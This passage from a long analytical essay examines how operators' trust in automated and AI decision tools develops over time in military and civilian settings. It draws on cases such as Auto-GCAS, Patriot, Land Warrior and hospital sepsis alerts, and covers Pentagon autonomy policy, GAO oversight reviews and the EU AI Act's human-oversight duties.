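Guo and Yang assume that people learn immediately whether the tool succeeded. Suppose instead that the tool is right 90 percent of the time, but the operator notices only one error in ten and counts the rest as successes. The tool then appears to be right 99 percent of the time, and trust settles at 0.97 instead of 0.75. People who choose targets with Maven may be in this position.

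The model also assumes that the tool's ability stays the same. Suppose an update makes a tool fail in five of its next ten uses. An operator with 100 earlier successes would still have trust of 0.85 (111/130), while a newcomer who saw the same ten results would have trust of 0.37 (11/30). Long experience steadies trust, but it can also make an operator slow to notice that an update has made the tool worse.

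This kind of model also leaves out what people hear from others, since it counts only their own experience. But most F-16 pilots came to trust Auto-GCAS without ever experiencing an activation. *TIP* (2023) models how trust spreads in teams of several people and robots. It draws on online reputation systems, which give buyers information about sellers they have never dealt with.

The model predicts trust but doesn't account for orders, which can determine whether operators use a tool. An operator who can switch the tool off after a bad first day may never see the successes that would have restored trust. An order to keep using a good tool could give the operator's trust time to recover.

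### How much trust a task requires

A level of trust that is enough for one task can be too little for the next. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, studied this with a two-seat aeroplane that can taxi, take off, cruise and land by itself while a pilot supervises from the cockpit or the ground. Like Auto-GCAS, its software takes action itself instead of advising the pilot. The tests produced about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023.

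Two test pilots and three engineers later reviewed cockpit videos and flight data. They marked how much they had trusted the software at each moment, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. When they trusted it less than they needed to, the pilot took over.

- While taxiing, they needed very little trust because the aircraft moved slowly. Pilots still sometimes took over out of impatience, since the software accelerated and braked more gently than they would have.
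- During take-off, they needed more as the aircraft gained speed, and the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software.
- In cruise, the software held its course more precisely than the pilot and gave a smoother ride, and trust slowly grew.
- During landing, they needed the most trust of all.

Pilots could also distrust software that they knew had finer control than they did. Some tests required rapid back-and-forth motions to measure the aircraft's stability. Pilots accepted stronger motions when they were flying than when the software was.

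A trust rating from a calm cruise therefore can't show whether a pilot will leave the software engaged during landing. But the ratings are weak evidence about what caused the pilots' behaviour, because nobody recorded trust during the flights and the participants reconstructed it partly from how often the pilot had disengaged the software. The published curves also cover only sample stretches of flight, so they don't show how trust changed over the three years. Five of the seven researchers worked for Ribbit, the company developing the software.

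### Expectations and the decision to keep using a tool

Research on ordinary computer systems separates the decision to adopt a tool from the decision to keep using it. Karahanna (1999) compared people who had not yet adopted a system with people already using it. Social pressure drove the intention to adopt, while users' own attitudes drove the intention to continue. A question that predicts who will try a tool may therefore not predict who will still use it a year later.

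Bhattacherjee and Sanford report that intentions to use a tool also have only a low-to-medium association with actual use, and suggest that the strength of a person's attitude may explain the gap. A soldier who has had a device for two weeks is unlikely to have a strong attitude towards it yet.

People judge a tool partly by what they expected it to do. *An Integrated Temporal Model of Belief and Attitude Change* examines beliefs about the iPad before use, at first use and later. It builds on Bhattacherjee and Premkumar's 2004 model, in which experience confirms or contradicts a person's expectations, and the resulting satisfaction or disappointment changes their beliefs and attitude.

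Users who expect a tool to deserve 9 out of 10 will be disappointed if they find it deserves 7, but they will be pleased with a worse tool that deserves 5 if they expected 3. An impressive demonstration can therefore raise opinions during testing and lower them afterwards. Guo and Yang's model has no separate term for disappointment. A success adds *s* to *a*, and a failure adds *f* to *b*, whether or not the person expected that result.

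### Why opinions in testing mispredict use

The tool that people use may differ from the one they tested. In *Individual Technology Acceptance Under Conditions of Change*, Wang and Butler criticise models of technology acceptance for ignoring this, and propose accounting for the speed, size and distribution of the changes. Engineers changed Land Warrior considerably between the soldiers' complaints and their time in Iraq, so the complaints could have been fair but still a poor forecast.

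Training may teach people how to operate a tool without showing them how it helps them do their job. In Nairobi, coaching with real cases may have helped persuade clinicians to act on AI Consult's warnings. Poor training can also lead people to trust a tool too much, as it did with the Patriot crews.

Some benefits depend on how many people use the tool. A soldier carries the full weight of a map display from the first day, but sees few comrades on the map until they switch on their own displays. A small trial can therefore show the full burden of a tool but only part of its benefit. It can also miss problems, such as the delays in Nairobi when many clinicians used the software at once.

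Operators may come to need the tool more. Yang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and worked manually when they didn't. Suppose a commander's trust in a digital map is 0.5, and his confidence in navigating with a paper map is 0.7. In a sandstorm that confidence falls to 0.2, and he switches to the digital map although he trusts it no more than before. This is roughly what happened to Charlton in Iraq. The need can also fall, as it did for Land Warrior when the battalion's work in Baquba changed.

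Trust can appear to rise between surveys because dissatisfied users may drop out of the sample. Suppose 50 of 100 operators approve of a tool in the first survey. Before the second, ten of those who approve and 30 of those who disapprove stop using it or stop answering. Approval rises from 50 to 67 percent (40 of 60), even though no one has changed their mind. This could explain part of the rise in F-16 pilots' trust, since the number who answered that survey also fell. Researchers can check for this by comparing the first answers of those who stayed with the first answers of those who left.

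When use is compulsory, usage figures can be high even if trust is low. Kentucky's judges may be an example. Karahanna's results suggest that pressure got the judges to start using the risk scores and that their own opinions mattered more later. Compulsion doesn't always leave trust low, since people who have to use a good tool may discover its merits.

Most field cases involve several of these causes at once. If a device and its training both improve and its users go to war between two surveys, comparing the surveys can't show how much each change affected trust.

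### When users stop checking

In many jobs, how often operators still check a tool matters more than how they rate it. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as reduced monitoring. In one strategy they model, a user checks every time until the tool has passed a set number of checks in a row, and then checks only occasionally. If one of these later checks reveals a problem, the user goes back to checking every time.

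A user who checks the first 20 of 1,000 outputs and then 5 percent of the rest makes about 69 checks. If the tool later becomes unsafe, this user will find out after about 20 more uses on average, assuming that a check always reveals the problem. A user who has stopped checking may never find out.

The developers in the model also respond to what users do. In the long run, users either reject unsafe tools, widely adopt unsafe tools, or widely adopt safe ones. They widely adopt safe tools only if penalties exceed the extra cost of making a tool safe and checks are easy enough for users to make at least occasionally. This mathematical result still needs testing on real operators, but it's a good reason to keep checks quick and easy even after operators come to trust a tool.

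In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried an AI system for literature reviews, and 22 said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. People who expected the system to save them more time were more willing to do this. None had completed a review with it, so their answers may reflect their general attitude to AI more than the tool's performance.

The same paper cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on designs that make people think before they accept advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but users rated them as less useful. An organisation that buys the tool its testers prefer could therefore end up with one that people rely on too much.

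Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines usage logs from Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software for its users. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Many of them seem to have switched from approving every action to stepping in when something went wrong.

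People who dislike the program are unlikely to reach 750 sessions, so the figures may partly reflect who stayed. The logs also don't record how many errors either group missed. Having people approve every step can also be a weak safeguard. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more approval requests.

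Two studies that followed their participants over time also give some reason for concern. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), daily use of AI rose from 76 to 96 percent over three surveys, while confidence in checking answers to complex problems fell from 65 to 59 percent. The drop could mean that people had lost skill, or that they had become more realistic about how hard checking is. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), about a fifth of participants went from relying on themselves to passively accepting a chatbot's guidance on news stories over four weeks.

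Reminders to think may not solve the problem for long. De Jong cautions that people who see the same prompt repeatedly may learn to answer it without thinking, just as they learn to dismiss repeated warnings.

### How little evidence goes beyond one session

Most research on AI-assisted decisions still takes place in a single session. *SPHERE* (2025) warns that novelty can bias such short tests, and that people's understanding of a system may change as they use it. Researchers also simulated the AI instead of building one in about a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

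De Jong lists only a few studies that follow people for longer. In repeated legal decisions, Kahr and colleagues found that trust depended on the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of errors. Riedl and Bogert tracked chess players and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they chose to use the AI's feedback. Experience alone therefore doesn't guarantee that people will use a tool well.

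Even studies that track people over time are usually short. The self-described longitudinal study in *Trust Development and Explainability* lasted seven days. The controlled chatbot studies described in *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) lasted three to 12 weeks. Mitchell and colleagues add that such studies lose participants and attract people who are willing to have their conversations recorded, and who may behave differently because they are being recorded. By comparison, the Manchus used Land Warrior in Iraq for 15 months, and F-16 pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS was still rising in the system's third year.

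## How military and civilian deployment differ

Most long-term records of how people use decision-support tools come from hospitals, but some of the most dangerous uses are military. Whether hospital evidence applies to military work depends on the conditions in which operators learn to trust a tool. These conditions usually differ between the two settings, though both have exceptions, and the quality of feedback may matter more than whether the setting is military or civilian.

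| Condition | Usual military setting | Usual civilian setting | Cases that don't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning that the tool was wrong | Quickly in exercises, late or never in war | Within hours or days for many hospital alerts | F-16 pilots feel a needless pull-up at once; judges never learn what a jailed defendant would have done |
| Refusing the tool | Commanders can order its use, and older systems may be gone | Professionals can usually overrule it | F-16 pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off; Allegheny call workers need approval to ignore a mandatory label |
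| Staff turnover | Planned moves every few years | Varies, but many people stay for years | Trainee doctors may change department every few months |
| Altering the tool | Programme office and contractor | Maker, though the buyer can often adjust thresholds | The Manchus got changes to Land Warrior within weeks |
| Answering for an error | Operator and chain of command, mostly through internal inquiries | Professional, employer and sometimes maker, through courts or regulators | Judges are largely immune from lawsuits but can lose their posts |
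| Deception | An enemy has every reason to try | Rare in hospitals, common in fraud detection | The ground doesn't try to deceive Auto-GCAS |
| Records of use | Often logged, seldom published | Often logged, sometimes published | The Pentagon's testing office published its criticism of IVAS; outsiders had to reveal the weaknesses of Epic's sepsis model |

### Orders, turnover, responsibility and enemies

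When operators can refuse a tool, their refusal shows developers that they distrust it, as it did when analysts in Somalia refused Maven's first software. Military orders to use a tool can hide that distrust, and so can civilian rules. For example, a call worker who needs a supervisor's approval to ignore a label may accept it to avoid the conversation.

Armed forces regularly move people to fill posts and broaden careers, and the unit loses what they know about a tool's faults unless somebody records it. CSET recommends that each unit appoint a Responsible AI officer to report incidents and pass on new information, and that units using AI be certified regularly. Repeated certification would show whether current staff know what their predecessors learned.

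An operator's experience with a tool can also become out of date when the tool changes, as the logistics planners found. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 sets rules for developers who use AI to write military software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a person must approve any AI-generated change to a function that affects safety or security, and teams must record which models and versions they used. Such records help investigators, but operators also need to be told what has changed. In American medicine, a device maker can ask the regulator to approve a plan of future changes along with the device, then make those changes without a new application. Hospitals often set the alert threshold themselves, so staff who move between two hospitals may find that the same tool gives far more alerts in one of them.

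The Pentagon holds the operator and the chain of command responsible for a decision, not the software, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This gives operators a reason to check the software's output, but not the time or evidence to do so. Military errors are also less likely than medical ones to come out in court, because lawsuits play a smaller part. American service members generally can't sue the government over injuries connected with their service, and contractors have a defence if they built equipment to specifications that the government approved. A patient, by contrast, can sue a hospital, which may then have to hand over its records.

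Of these conditions, deception has the weakest civilian parallel. CSET lists it among the reasons why commanders' data may be skewed. Suppose software identifies ordinary vehicles correctly 95 percent of the time and disguised ones 40 percent of the time. If 5 percent of vehicles are disguised, it is right about 92 percent of the time overall. If the enemy learns of this weakness and disguises 60 percent of them, accuracy falls to 62 percent, even though the software hasn't changed. Operators who trust it because of its record would then be relying on outdated evidence. A hospital's patient population may also change, as it did with Covid, but patients aren't trying to defeat the sepsis alert.

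### Military testing and urgent fielding

Before a major military system goes into full production, US law normally requires an operational test, in which ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. DOT&E oversees these tests and reports to Congress. But a test can satisfy the law without producing much information about trust. GAO found that the Pentagon's general testing policies did not fully follow good product-development practices, such as involving testers early and asking users for feedback repeatedly.

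Plummer argues that AI programmes can pass most of their major reviews without meaningful input from operators. He blames a dispute over who decides what "trustworthy" means. Engineers tend to want software that resists tampering, lawyers and compliance staff want explanations and human approval, and operators want something they would use under pressure. In his view, official reviews favour whatever is easiest to measure and defend. He proposes a senior official who would settle conflicts between these definitions and could hold back a programme that operators lacked confidence in.

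Urgent fielding shortens or skips the test, as it did with Blue Force Tracking. A Pentagon memorandum on defences against drones now justifies such speed by requiring officials to treat delay as an operational risk, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials may grant interim approval when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. Anyone who denies a request must document the reasons, and if no decision comes within 30 days, the requesting unit must notify the defence secretary's office.

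Giving units less-tested equipment can be reasonable, since a base without a defence against drones is in danger every day. But more of the equipment's faults will then first appear in use, so somebody has to look for them.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Its leaders want to connect robotics companies with military units and use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat is a reasonable test of a drone, which either reaches its target or doesn't, but a much poorer test of software that recommends targets, because the software's mistakes often go unnoticed.

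### The directive on autonomy in weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's main policy on weapons that can select or attack targets with some independence. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. According to Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), the directive is meant to ensure that such weapons work as intended, operate only within set geographical limits and allow people to end an engagement. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must also use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

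The policy doesn't ban any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the experiments on cadets and aircraft recognition, presented the 2023 version as a Pentagon official. He told reporters, including Breaking Defense, that it also doesn't cover early research and field experiments. Human Rights Watch (2023) took the revision as a sign that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures, but called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

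The original version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required controls that trained operators could readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off and traceable feedback on the system's status. Such feedback might have helped the Patriot officer who didn't realise that his batteries were in automatic mode. It would not have shown him that the missile on his screen was false, because it covers the system's status and not its accuracy.

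The directive also concerns weapons, while much of the software in this field only advises. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition. If the definition covers only the weapon, a person who approves a target on Maven's advice and then sends a piloted aircraft may not be using an autonomous weapon, however little they checked the advice.

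On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports Gallego's objection that rewriting it so quickly could put American and allied troops at risk. The deadline fell in early September, but no public report of a new version had appeared by early December.

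The military also revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April. The new version envisages systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the document isn't classified, but the public can read only the 2018 version. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If the new doctrine takes effect as written, that human's job would shift towards stopping actions the AI has started, as in Patriot's automatic mode.

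### Monitoring military AI after issue

A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six principles for responsible AI, one of which encourages real-time monitoring. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reviewed how the department was applying them. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the 2021 document is a memo and not a formal instruction.

GAO surveyed officials responsible for ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which partly excuses the uncertainty, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The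 ten projects are also a small sample of the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had reported by February. But monitoring is hard to add later if nobody has planned to record what operators did and whether the tool was right.

The department also lacks people to do this work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council for sharing problems across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on staffing and the council but had not carried them out by 22 October.

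The Pentagon presents responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, because it expects people to hesitate less over software they have reason to trust. Yet its January 2026 strategy puts speed first, and Hegseth said that month that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". Speed and responsible AI conflict only if monitoring delays fielding, and much monitoring happens after a tool is fielded. For example, a unit could receive a tool today and still have to report the tool's errors every month.

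However, outsiders would find it hard to check such reports. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones, which probably include some of the most sensitive.

### Hospitals and civilian agencies

Medicine has a legal system for reporting faults after a product goes on sale. American manufacturers must tell the FDA when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Hospitals must also report deaths to the FDA, and many of the reports go into a public database.

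Surveillance of this kind is better at detecting a pump that stops than an alert that nobody heeds. If a nurse dismisses a correct sepsis warning after 40 needless ones, no part has failed, and the hospital may see only a patient who died of sepsis. The surveillance can therefore miss both over-reliance and under-reliance. It also applies only to software that counts as a medical device. Hospitals had been using Epic's sepsis model for eight years when the FDA cleared the commercial form of TREWS.

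Hospitals therefore do much of the daily supervision. Michigan could pause its alerts when nurses complained, and Johns Hopkins could run TREWS silently before showing it to anyone. Some health systems lack the staff for this. GAO found that the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a national hospital network, struggled to comply with federal AI policies, hire people with AI skills and find enough technical resources.

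The Pentagon has much the same problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO compared how the Pentagon and three civilian agencies buy AI and recommended that all four collect and apply the lessons they learn.

Civilian rules can also be loose. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI for arrests or denying benefits, and requires human oversight of high-impact uses. But a revision in autumn 2026 lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, if the exception is lawful, fits government-wide policy and comes with documented reasons (MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*).

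### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias in law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out its text with this year's changes. For systems that the Act classes as high-risk, it divides the work between the maker and the organisation using the tool:

- **Human oversight (Article 14).** The maker must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it.
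- **Use (Article 26).** The organisation must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- **Monitoring after sale (Article 72).** The maker must collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its life.

The authority to override protects operators by giving them a right to refuse that soldiers often lack. Awareness of automation bias protects them less. The West Point cadets' background in AI didn't predict fewer mistakes, and people can know that over-reliance exists without recognising it in themselves. Operators would have something more definite to act on if their organisation showed them how often they accept wrong advice, but Article 14 doesn't require this.

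Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. Kentucky's judges drifted back towards their old habits over several years, and a court that deleted its records after six months couldn't have detected the change.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the National Law Review, the first group includes AI used in law enforcement and employment, and the second includes medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay mainly to late technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. It also weakens a general duty on training. Organisations used to have to ensure that staff knew enough about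 AI, but now need only take measures to support their learning.

The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not the type of software, so a police force that adopted an army's image-recognition tool couldn't rely on the exclusion. European armies can write similar rules for themselves, but the Act doesn't require them to.

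In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI that builds on work by the defence company QinetiQ, Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue that more human oversight won't prevent misuse by itself. They consider the organisation around the tool, including its command structure, training and careers, the hardest and arguably most important part of trust. That fits the Patriot shootings, where a person was in charge each time. Their argument has less force against the EU's approach, because Article 26 puts duties on the organisation as well as on the overseer.

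### Feedback or uniform

Civilian operators are freer to refuse and have more open records, but in these cases their trust is not consistently better calibrated than that of military operators. F-16 pilots in peacetime have some of the best feedback of any operators. A pilot knows within seconds that a pull-up was needless, the aircraft records it, and engineers and colleagues can examine the recording. Judges work in public, with no enemy and few orders, but may never learn whether a score was right.

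Judges have trouble evaluating a risk score partly because a single outcome can't prove it wrong. Suppose a judge releases 200 people whom the tool gives a 10 percent chance of committing another crime, and 20 of them do. The tool's estimate was exactly right, but the judge may remember 20 mistakes. A court would have to compile figures for the whole group to show that the score had worked.

Feedback can also vary within one job. A doctor who confirms a false sepsis alert may learn of the mistake when the test results arrive, but one who dismisses a true alert may go off shift and never hear what happened.

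A rough calculation compares the effect of feedback with that of staff turnover. Assume that people arrive at a steady rate, all stay for the same time, and come across recognisable errors at random. The share of current staff who have never seen the tool make a mistake would be:

| | Staff stay three years | Staff stay ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One recognisable error per person per year | 32% | 10% |
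| One recognisable error per person every ten years | 86% | 63% |

A unit with good feedback whose members leave after three years has more people who know the tool can fail than an office with poor feedback whose staff stay for ten. This can be true even if the tool makes as many errors in both places, because people learn only from the errors they can recognise. An organisation that can't keep its people longer could therefore gain a lot by showing them more errors, for example in simulators or reviews of past cases.

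This argument still rests on a few dissimilar cases. Auto-GCAS also had a long development, an aim every pilot shares and few nuisance activations, any of which could explain pilots' trust. Most pilots also relied on other people's feedback rather than their own. A fairer test would give the same tool to two similar groups and promptly tell only one of them how each recommendation turned out.

Whether a tool is used in military or civilian work still matters indirectly, because operators learn less about its errors in war. An army may get better feedback than a court during exercises but worse feedback in war. Operators who formed their trust in a tool during exercises could then carry that trust into war, where they can no longer correct it.

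### Whether danger changes reliance

Some people would object that combat is different in kind because operators may die. There is a good case that danger changes reliance even if it leaves trust alone. Let *p* be the probability that a warning is true, *L* the loss from ignoring a true warning, and *F* the loss from acting on a false one. Acting is the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when

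*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

If acting on a false warning is as bad as ignoring a true one, the operator should act when the warning is more than 50 percent likely to be true. If ignoring a true warning is nine times worse, perhaps because a missile would kill the crew, the threshold falls to 10 percent. Two crews could therefore trust a warning equally, but only the crew in danger would fire.

The same formula gives the opposite result when the tool proposes an attack. If striking the wrong building is nine times worse than missing the right one, the operator should want to be 90 percent sure before approving the attack. Operators can therefore rely more on warnings when they are in danger themselves, and less on proposed targets when civilians are in danger. That would fit both the Patriot crews' readiness to fire and the caution of the Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare*. The same reasoning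 applies in civilian work, where a nurse may sensibly respond to a doubtful alert because a missed case of sepsis can kill.

A stronger claim is that fear or stress makes people misjudge a tool, beyond what the stakes justify. CSET warns that organisations may rely on these tools too much in extreme situations, when they are more willing to take risks, and that stress may affect users' biases. This is plausible, since a frightened person may have less attention for checking. But CSET offers it as a caution to commanders, not as an experimental result, and other evidence suggests the opposite. Kohn and colleagues note that people facing high risk tend to rely on themselves, and the test pilot in the self-flying aeroplane kept a hand near the switch during take-off.

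The combat cases can't show whether danger itself changes how operators trust their tools, because other difficulties were always present too. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in danger, but it also had about a minute to decide, poor communications and training that discouraged doubt. Charlton was in a war when he turned to his digital map, but he was also in a sandstorm. Time pressure might account for much of what looks like an effect of danger, and it is also common in hospital emergency departments, where there is no combat.

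Experimenters can't ethically threaten people's lives, and a penalty of a few points is a poor substitute. They could at least give the same crews the same simulated tracks and time limit, and vary only whether the missile seems to be heading for them or for empty desert. Armed forces could also compare a unit's logs from quiet days with those from days under attack, although the attacks would bring more alerts and less sleep as well as more danger.
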